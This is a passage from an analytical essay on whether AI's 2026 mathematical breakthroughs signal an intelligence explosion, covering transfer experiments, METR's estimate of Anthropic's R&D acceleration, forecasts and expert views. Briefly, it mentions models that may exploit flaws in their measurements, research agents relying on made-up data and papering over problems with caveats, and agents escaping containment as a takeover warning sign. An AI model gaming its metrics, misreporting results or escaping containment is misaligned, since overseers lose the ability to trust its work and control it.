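These results don't directly establish a limit on leading systems, because the models above have at most 32 billion weights and their training was short. Chen and colleagues used about 7,500 problems, whereas AlphaProof practised on millions. Outsiders can't repeat Yue and colleagues' comparison on the systems that did the famous mathematics of 2026, because the companies don't release the base models.

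People at those companies are confident. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told *Nature* in May 2026 that a year earlier people had thought language models might never go beyond their training data (Castelvecchi 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the proofs since then support him. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not in any model's training data, and a base model would almost certainly not have found it in any feasible number of attempts. For an argument that long, it makes little practical difference whether training adds an ability or makes a solution more likely.

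However, the proofs don't show how much verified rewards contributed, because larger models, longer running times and hints from experts also helped. The proofs are also consistent with the pattern in the small models, since the best-known AI results of 2026 mostly combine existing techniques in new ways.

### Whether mathematical training improves other abilities

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) reports the main experiment on transfer. The researchers first tested more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics and found that many were no better at other things, or had got worse. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems by two methods. One was imitation, in which the model learned to reproduce correct solutions from a larger model. The other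 was reinforcement, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 contest mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
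| Common sense about time | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Imitation and reinforcement both made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation damaged several of its other abilities. Reinforcement improved every score in the table, although the model trained only on mathematics. Reinforcement raised the programming score by 10.9 points, while imitation lowered it by 7.8.

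The likely reason is that imitation pushes a model towards another model's way of writing, whereas reinforcement selects from what the model already writes. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement changed the models' internals much less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, it mainly affected connecting words such as "but" and "so". This fits Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Habits like checking a step or trying another approach are also useful well outside mathematics.

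Some of the gains may be less impressive than they look, because base models often lose marks when they don't put their answers in the expected form. A score of 10.7% for planning suggests that something like this happened here. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a clear case, in which the base model scored 13% on a standard mathematics test largely because of the answer format. Training it to imitate solutions to a different kind of problem raised its score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. The 10-point gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain from imitation.

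Some mathematical training transfers poorly to other tasks. *Gym-V* (2026) compared six kinds of training on visual tasks and found that geometry transferred worst. Its total benefit to other tasks was about half that of the best kind, and it made the models worse at some tasks. The models seem to have learned shortcuts that worked only for geometry.

Huan and colleagues did not test whether mathematical training makes a model better at AI research, which is the important question for an intelligence explosion. Their closest test was in programming, and it used short, well-defined problems that a computer can mark. A research project also involves deciding what to try and working out over days or weeks why it failed. The improvement of 10.9 points on short problems is a reason to expect some benefit to AI research, but it does not show how large that benefit would be. It would be easy to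 extend their design by testing the same model on AI research tasks before and after training it on mathematics alone.

### Kucharski's argument

Some companies have bet that skill in mathematics will transfer broadly to other fields. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, the founders of the start-up Harmonic expect an AI that is very good at mathematics to reason better in science, engineering and other areas, as people who excel at mathematics often do.

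In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski replies that people have tried this before. Enlightenment thinkers hoped to base law and politics on mathematics. The Prussian legal code of 1794 had more than 17,000 articles and aimed to cover every possible case. But it left technical terms undefined and gave no answer in many situations, so judges had to rely on their own interpretation. Kucharski concludes that many important decisions have no provably correct answer, because people first have to choose what they want.

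The history is a stronger argument against turning the world into axioms than against training a model on mathematics. Huan and colleagues' model got better at common-sense questions about time, though nobody had written axioms for common sense. An intelligence explosion also requires much less than Kucharski means by intelligence, because a machine could be bad at deciding what is fair and still be excellent at making language models more efficient.

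But part of his argument applies directly to AI research. He observes that code can run without errors and produce the expected output even when the model it implements rests on indefensible assumptions. Someone has to judge those assumptions, and no automatic test does this. The transfer experiments don't rebut this point, because all their tests have known answers.

### Which parts of AI research a machine can check

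Training with verified rewards needs an automatic check that is practical to run a huge number of times. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the method as fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. AI research includes tasks like these but also very different ones.

| Work | How to check it | Compared with checking a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that an algorithm is correct | Lean | the same |
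| Making existing code faster | run both versions and compare outputs and times | nearly as cheap |
| Writing new software | automatic tests | cheap, but tests miss some mistakes |
| Improving how small models learn | train a small model and measure it | hours or days of computing, with some luck in the result |
| Designing a leading model | train it at full size | months, on a very large number of chips |
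| Choosing research questions, or deciding what a test should measure | expert judgement and later experience | no automatic check |

AlphaEvolve's savings for Google came from the second row. The lower rows are a problem because reinforcement learning needs so many attempts. Suppose a model needs a million scored attempts to become good at a task. If each attempt is an experiment that runs for an hour on one chip, a thousand chips can finish them all in about six weeks, which a large AI company can easily afford. If each attempt needs all thousand chips for a day, the same training takes more than 2,700 years.

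Companies can therefore train models to be good at small experiments much as they train them to prove theorems. But a model trained this way would learn what works in small models, and some of that fails at full size. It might also learn to exploit flaws in the measurement, as Eurisko's heuristic H59 did. Lean leaves far less room for this, because a false statement has no valid proof.

Choosing research questions is the hardest part to train. A Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discusses how confirming a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. AI researchers usually find out sooner whether a direction was worth taking, but even two years is far too long to wait for a training signal. A model would have to learn this judgement from human examples or by transfer from work that a computer can check.

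## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

By the autumn of 2026, AI was finding proofs and counterexamples about as well as the best mathematicians. If Wang is right that AI research is easier than mathematics, AI should have started improving faster around the same time. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had been until a year earlier. But this speed-up began in October 2025, when AI was still weak at research mathematics, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own.

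AI companies also publish many figures about how much they use AI, but most of these are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving.

### Code, supervision, productivity and pace

People often confuse four measures: the share of code that AI writes, the share of work it does without close supervision, staff productivity, and how fast the models' capabilities improve. An intelligence explosion is a change in the last of these, and the other three can rise a long way without one.

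Suppose a researcher's project used to take ten weeks: two writing code, three deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and five waiting for experiments to finish. Now AI writes the code, and the researcher spends one week instructing it and checking its code. AI's share of the code has risen from zero to 100%, but it still does no work without close supervision, because the researcher checks everything. The researcher's own work takes four weeks instead of five, so productivity is up by 25%. The project takes nine weeks instead of ten, so the pace of research is up by only 11%.

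AI can also speed up research without writing any code. If an AI could predict which half of the experiments would fail, the waiting would drop to two and a half weeks and the project would go a third faster.

### How much of the work AI does

AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that such figures probably overstate the gain because they measure the quantity of code, not its quality.

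The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did at least large chunks of more than 90% of the work, including that 26%. Anthropic had found no part of its research that Claude carried out fully autonomously.

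OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks by themselves. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If people still have to find out why an experiment went wrong, that step can delay a project however fast the rest goes.

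Agents do much better when a project has a clear measure of success. Anthropic gave a group of them a human-chosen open problem in AI safety, about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week, and the agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with no such measure. The experimenters gave agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, then asked the original authors to review the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents, which mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, received rejection scores of two out of six on one paper and one out of six on the other.

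The agents had read the literature and run hundreds of experiments without help. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of results from poor or made-up data. When problems turned up in their own automatic reviews, they mostly added caveats. Neither spent even half its $3,000 budget. They lacked something that seems close to what Gowers calls a nose, the sense of which approaches are worth pursuing. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anthropic's researchers were using much stronger models by October.

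### How much more the staff get done

The most careful measurements of productivity come from METR, which also measures the length of tasks AI can complete. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

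METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had been in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were statistically compatible with no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. The method becomes less useful as the tools improve, because the people who gain the most drop out of the comparison.

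METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. METR (2026) illustrates the difference with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand might have taken days, so the speed-up is enormous. But the researcher would probably never have spent days on it, so the gain in value is small.

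Staff at AI companies give much higher figures. In Anthropic's survey of 130 employees, the typical answer was that AI quadrupled their output, a figure Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate. By October, users of the company's best internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. The employees were answering informal Slack polls without much thought, and a gain for one person doesn't mean an equal gain for the whole company (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

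OpenAI asked its researchers a better question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and the 12-fold gain was reported by different people, but the two estimates are so far apart that at least one way of asking must be badly misleading.

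Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. To see why, suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that every result takes a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if the code then took no time, they could do only twice as much other work, so they would produce twice as many results and need only twice as much code. The eightfold increase doesn't fit these assumptions. Either researchers are substituting code for other work, for example by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, or much of the new code has little value.

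Kwa's conclusion assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. One comment in a discussion of Kwa's note suggests that people may be testing more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

### How fast the models are improving

Anthropic let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) The main calculation was simple:

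1. Anthropic combines each model's scores on many tests into a single index.
2. METR compared how fast the index had risen before and after October 2025.
3. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

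The estimate relies heavily on models that outsiders can't test. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. From the released models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no lasting change in the rate.

METR adds that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The choice of scale also matters, as Chalmers warned about explosive growth in general. Gaining points twice as fast means twice the progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress at every level of the index.

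A few weeks earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's working code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input. It adds that the share of changes staff handed over completely to agents had risen only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and that people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.

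Google DeepMind's index, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The laboratory had too little data to tell a 30% speed-up from chance, so its pace may still have changed. A speed-up of 1.3 times would be at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The two companies had similar shares of AI-written code, so that measure would not have shown which was speeding up more.

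At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, sounded much more confident. He told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up the laboratory's progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Google had released three models after Argon by then, so his statement and the earlier one could both be true. But the interview included no figure for how much the models had contributed, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes.

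### Other reasons for faster progress

AI companies were also buying more chips, spending more money and hiring more people. Extra compute is the most obvious rival explanation for the acceleration. But Anthropic had been adding compute throughout the period, so compute could explain the change only if it had started growing faster in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

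Rodriguez reports that METR also considered whether hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could explain the acceleration. Any of these might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that without AI's help, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

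Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

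Compute and money are harder to rule out as explanations at Google. The laboratory attributed Argon's unusually high score to more investment and more compute, not to help from AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure. In the interview where he credited self-improvement, Kavukcuoglu also listed computing infrastructure and custom chips among Google's advantages.

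The companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate how much AI is speeding up their research. When METR published its report, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors would welcome news that its products were improving twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had also promised stricter security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said that it had not reached that point. METR thought the public version of that assessment understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May METR had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR).

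Google's safety report found no significant acceleration of AI research and rated the risk from such acceleration as low for now. But the same week, in a video promoting Argon, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini was already helping to build the next Gemini.

METR has less at stake than either company. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it depends on them for access and uses computing they provide. Zvi reports that METR's researchers had not expected so large a speed-up, which is another reason to take the estimate seriously.

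### Whether the mathematics had anything to do with it

The dates make it unlikely that mathematical ability caused the acceleration. Anthropic's index began to rise faster in October 2025. Three months later, Litt still judged the models capable of solving problems at about contest level. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture came in May 2026, and the Riemann proof came on 20 November, after METR had finished collecting its data.

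A more likely explanation is that the same general improvements made models better at both mathematics and research work. Verified rewards train a model to write working code as well as proofs, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by making its own discoveries. So progress in mathematics was a sign that AI would soon be useful in AI research. This partly supports Wang, because someone who saw AI's mathematical results in the summer of 2026 and inferred that AI research was speeding up would have been right about Anthropic.

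It is too early to know whether the best machine mathematicians will speed up AI research further. Training a leading model takes months, and the research behind it starts earlier, so anything the models of autumn 2026 contributed to AI research will show up mostly in models that companies finish in 2027.

An intelligence explosion would require the pace of progress to keep rising, not just to double once. If it stayed at double, five years of progress would take two and a half years. A single comparison of the periods before and after October 2025 can't show that the pace will keep rising. For evidence of that, METR would need to find that the rate had risen again in 2027, by a similar or larger factor, without a matching rise in the growth of compute.

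### The AI Futures Project's forecast

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, concluded that the pace would keep rising. The forecasters had already moved their predicted dates earlier. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

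In the November update, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down a great deal. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

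The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, presumably METR's estimate for Anthropic, published five days earlier. A doubled pace could move the date by about that much. From early November 2026 to the end of 2028 is 26 months. At twice the pace, the same progress would take 13 months and finish in early December 2027. This calculation is rough because the old forecast already allowed for some speed-up from AI, so a date in 2027 probably also requires the pace to keep rising.

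The result of this calculation depends heavily on METR's uncertainty about the pace. At 1.3 times the old pace, the 26 months would shrink to 20 and end in July 2028, while at three times the old pace they would shrink to less than nine and end in the summer of 2027.

Extrapolating the share of work that Claude leads gives a similar date. Zvi quotes a calculation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. But the rise in Claude's share from 1% to 26% mostly reflects the tasks that were easiest to hand over. The remaining tasks include the debugging that GPT-6 can't do and the judgement that the agents lacked in the open-ended test, and each percentage point of them may take much longer to hand over.

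The forecast depends most on the assumption that there will be no serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, and METR found no sign of one. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks as it got more detailed information, and it had little confidence in its final view.

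## What experts and forecasters infer from AI's success in mathematics

The AI Futures Project based its forecast mainly on evidence that AI was speeding up one company's research. Other people have reasoned directly from AI's success in mathematics. Some think an AI mathematician would cause an intelligence explosion, while others think only that it would be a sign that one is near. The second claim can be true even if the first is false.

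### Cause and sign

An AI mathematician would be a reason to expect faster progress in AI even if it worked only on prime numbers and never helped anyone build a better model. The improvements that produced it, such as better training methods and more compute, would probably also be producing AI that can do AI companies' research.

Mathematical ability could cause an intelligence explosion, or it could only be a sign that one is coming. If it is a cause, the explosion would be delayed if every AI company agreed never to train its models on mathematics or use them for it. If it is only a sign, the explosion would come just as soon under that agreement, but with less warning. The timing at Anthropic fits the second possibility better, because its models began improving faster months before AI was much good at research mathematics.

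### How far a sign should move a forecast

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion is near. Suppose also that a human-level creative AI mathematician has an 80% chance of appearing if an explosion is near and a 40% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 equally likely futures, an explosion is near in 20, and the mathematician appears in 16 of those. It also appears in 32 of the other 80. An explosion is near in 16 of the 48 futures with a mathematician, so if one appears, this person should raise their estimate from 20% to about 33%.

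If no AI mathematician had appeared, the probability of an explosion should have fallen to 4 in 52, or about 8%. Anyone who counts the appearance of an AI mathematician as evidence for an explosion would also have to count its absence as evidence against one.

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, and the result depends on the starting probability and on the factor of two.

| Starting probability | If the mathematician is twice as likely when an explosion is near | Five times as likely | Ten times as likely |
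|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 71% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 91% |

The factor by which the mathematician raises the odds of an explosion depends mostly on how likely the machine was to appear without one. If mathematics is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check proofs, companies would probably have built the machine whether or not an explosion was near, and the factor is close to one. If the chance of getting the machine without an explosion was 40%, the factor is at most 2.5, because the chance of getting it with an explosion can't exceed 100%. A 20% probability of an explosion could then rise to at most 38%.

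The factor also depends on what people already know. Someone who has raised their estimate because of METR's findings has already counted some of the progress that produced the mathematician, so the mathematician should raise their estimate by less.

The factor doesn't depend on how surprising the news is. If the machine had a 4% chance of appearing with an explosion near and a 2% chance otherwise, its arrival would be very surprising either way, but the factor would still be two. The Riemann proof was a surprise of this size. Zvi reports that the Metaculus forecast a week earlier was 2035, and that about five weeks earlier Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". The surprise is a reason to think that AI progress in general is faster than forecasters believed, but people can easily overcorrect. Within days, traders on a prediction market raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before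 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, which Zvi called an overreaction.

Ordinary test results seem to have a factor close to one. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's test scores about equally well. If both groups expect similar scores, the scores reveal little about which group is right about the longer term.

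### Warning signs chosen in advance

In September 2026, a week after the Navier–Stokes result, Aaronson argued that AI's success in mathematics was a very strong warning sign. He recalled that twenty years ago, computer scientists who dismissed the idea of an AI takeover would say that plenty of warning signs would come first. The time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Clay Institute's million-dollar ones. Aaronson said he was only applying the sceptics' own standard. He thought that if someone had sent the news of the previous few weeks back to 2006, it would obviously have looked like the beginning of a singularity.

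Aaronson means something closer to Vinge's singularity than to Good's explosion. He no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers, and he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

The sceptics of 2006 chose their sign in advance, so nobody can have picked it afterwards to suit a conclusion. But they chose it without knowing how a machine would solve a Clay problem, and they probably assumed that a machine able to do so could do most other intellectual work too. In a fair version of Aaronson's test, they would also learn that AI agents with six days and $3,000 had failed to write an acceptable paper on AI.

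People have been wrong before about which achievement would show that AI could match humans in general. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected the medal to be just one more test that AI passed. Three years later, in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel agreed that Sanderson had been right.

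Patel then asked the same question about a Clay problem, and Sanderson thought the answer depended on how it was solved. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery once showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula about the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis, and Dyson recognised it from the study of atomic nuclei. A language model knows both fields, so it should be good at finding such links, but that skill has little to do with office work. Fermat's Last Theorem was different, because mathematicians had to build two huge bodies of theory before anyone could connect them. Sanderson thought current models lacked the ability to build such theories. Early descriptions of the Riemann proof sound more like a new connection than a new theory, so by his reasoning it is a weaker sign than its fame suggests.

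Yudkowsky also points out that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign. Separately, Zvi quotes him as saying that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody can make a bomb from that uranium, but the same equipment might soon produce material that would work. This is a better argument than the sceptics' old list because it identifies what mathematics and AI research have in common, though it covers only the parts of AI research that a computer can check with little compute.

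### Mathematicians on their own future

At a press conference on 23 July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes him as "quite confident" that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. He replied to doubts that AI could build theories by saying that the doubters kept changing their objection. They had first said that AI could talk but would never do mathematics, then that it could do contest problems but never research.

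That record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do, but, as Klainerman objects, it doesn't explain how a machine would learn to build theories. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same time, expected people to keep inventing theories while AI filled in a growing share of the technical details. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI that week held similar views.

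In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker expects AI to be at least as creative as the most creative living mathematicians "pretty soon", which is more than most mathematicians accept. His conclusions are mostly about his profession rather than an intelligence explosion. He expects universities to value teaching and clear explanation more, and mathematicians to spend more time explaining what machines have found. He also objects to calling mathematics "solved", since Gödel's work implies there will always be problems the best AI can't solve.

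Daniel Litt's views changed more than most. In an interview with Epoch AI in January 2026, he said that the models' ability varied greatly between fields. They were better than he was at proving inequalities, where they could write code to explore the problem. In algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for the answer and added a step or two. He also thought they were weak in number theory, where Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis ten months later.

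Litt lost an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, on whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. In March 2025 he made another bet, with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, AI can write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, for at most $100,000 of computing each and without detailed mathematical guidance. Litt, who will judge the result, offered odds of three to one, which implies that he gave Besiroglu at most a 25% chance of winning. In February 2026 Litt wrote that he expected to lose this bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*.

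The Riemann proof wouldn't meet the terms of this bet, because Alpöge supplied the approach. Those terms are a better test for a human-level creative mathematician than proving any famous theorem, since a machine without guidance would have to find a question worth a paper in the *Annals* as well as answer it. Litt told The World that even then, he expects people working with AI to do better research than AI alone (*AI is rapidly changing math, and mathematicians are defining their role*, 2026).

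In January Litt also said that he saw nothing special about mathematics, and that the main obstacle there, as everywhere else, was that AI couldn't do tasks that take a person months. If he is right, a machine that could do months of original mathematics would have overcome the main obstacle to automating AI research, and its arrival would be a very strong sign that such automation was possible. But in the autumn Claude completed an enormously long proof while leading models still failed at much shorter debugging tasks in AI research, which counts against this. Long tasks seem to be easier for AI when a computer can check the work along the way.

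### From mathematicians to machine-learning scientists

Some people do claim that an AI mathematician would cause an explosion. The clearest version is Lovre's *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, an undated essay that argues as follows:

1. Pure mathematics offers almost unlimited self-play, so machines will become superhuman there first.
2. Mathematical ability generalises widely, so superhuman applied mathematicians, including machine-learning scientists, will follow soon afterwards.
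3. These machines will quickly make many years' worth of progress in the design and training of AI. They will need some experiments, but will learn much more from each one than people do.
4. Soon after that, machines will be superhuman at everything.

Lovre concludes that superhuman AI mathematicians are both necessary and sufficient for AI to transform the world in the near term. The first step of the argument has held up well for proofs. The second step is that mathematical ability transfers to other fields, and the experiments by Huan and colleagues support only a weak version of this claim. The third step assumes that better judgement can replace most experiments, but even well-chosen experiments take time to run.

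The early acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against the claim that superhuman mathematicians are necessary. Lovre could reply that a doubling of pace is not a transformation, and that much greater acceleration will require machines with deeper mathematical insight.

AI companies have a financial reason to encourage the inference from mathematics to general superintelligence. Harmonic's founders built their company on it, and Alexandr Wang, who drew the same inference from the Riemann proof, runs AI at Meta. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, wondered in *End of Civilization News* why obscure results about Erdős problems were getting so much publicity. He found an answer in financial news reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would soon sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Woit admits that he isn't well informed about what AI can do.

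Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, quotes a related criticism of the unit distance result by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport thought the work might be more about marketing a new model than advancing mathematics. He compared OpenAI to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because its most impressive results came in the few areas that suited its methods. If he is right, success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will succeed in other fields.

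A commercial motive is a reason to doubt what companies say their results mean, but not the results themselves, which Lean can check. Their forecasts can still be right, too. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Clay problem. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about 20 months later.

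### What mathematicians expected earlier

Gowers asked in an essay published in 2000, long before language models, whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. He thought that computers would probably be better than people at proving theorems by then. Alex Kontorovich recommended the essay in January 2026 to Franz Huschenbeth, who had been writing about a "Math Singularity". Huschenbeth (2026), in *Discussion*, says he means a singularity from the human point of view, when people can no longer tell a better system from a worse one. He thinks Go reached it around the time of AlphaZero. Another participant disagreed, because newer programs can give the best human players a bigger head start and still win, so people can tell them apart. A singularity of this kind can happen in one field and leave the rest of the world much as it was.

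In late 2024 Epoch AI interviewed Gowers, Tao, Borcherds and the Olympiad coach Evan Chen. All four thought that machines could in principle automate mathematical research completely. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people in "about ten years or so". He remembered strong chess players saying, 20 or 30 years earlier, that computers would never understand certain things about the game and would soon stop improving, but the computers did not stop. He expected people and machines to work together for a short period, after which human help would only make the results worse. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, though a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might manage it within a decade.

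Borcherds's comparison with chess supports the extension premise well, but it counts against treating success in mathematics as a sign of anything wider. Chess programs became far better than the best human players, and no intelligence explosion followed. Mathematics is a better sign than chess mainly because general language models can do it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Mathematicians are well placed to judge whether a proof is original, but AI researchers know more about what slows down AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which took place in the autumn of 2023. The 2,778 respondents had recently published at leading AI venues and were about 15% of those contacted. About 300 of them assessed the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up technological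 progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback could within five years make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct between 41% and 60%.

The researchers also asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which they called high-level machine intelligence.

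| Outcome | Median probability | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 298 |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 297 |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 281 |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 60% | 282 |

The medians had hardly changed since 2016. These researchers were answering questions about what follows once AI does nearly all research, or every task, so we can't infer from their answers what they would expect from a machine that was only a great mathematician.

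Their predicted dates are more relevant. In 2023 they expected, on average, that AI would write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years, prove theorems fit for top journals in 22, and solve a problem like the Clay ones in 27, or about 2050. They expected high-level machine intelligence at about the same time, by 2047, so solving a Clay problem would have been a sign that machines could already do nearly any job. But AI solved one in 2026, when it still couldn't reliably write a good machine-learning paper. The researchers got the order wrong as well as the dates, which makes the solution a weaker sign than they would have thought.

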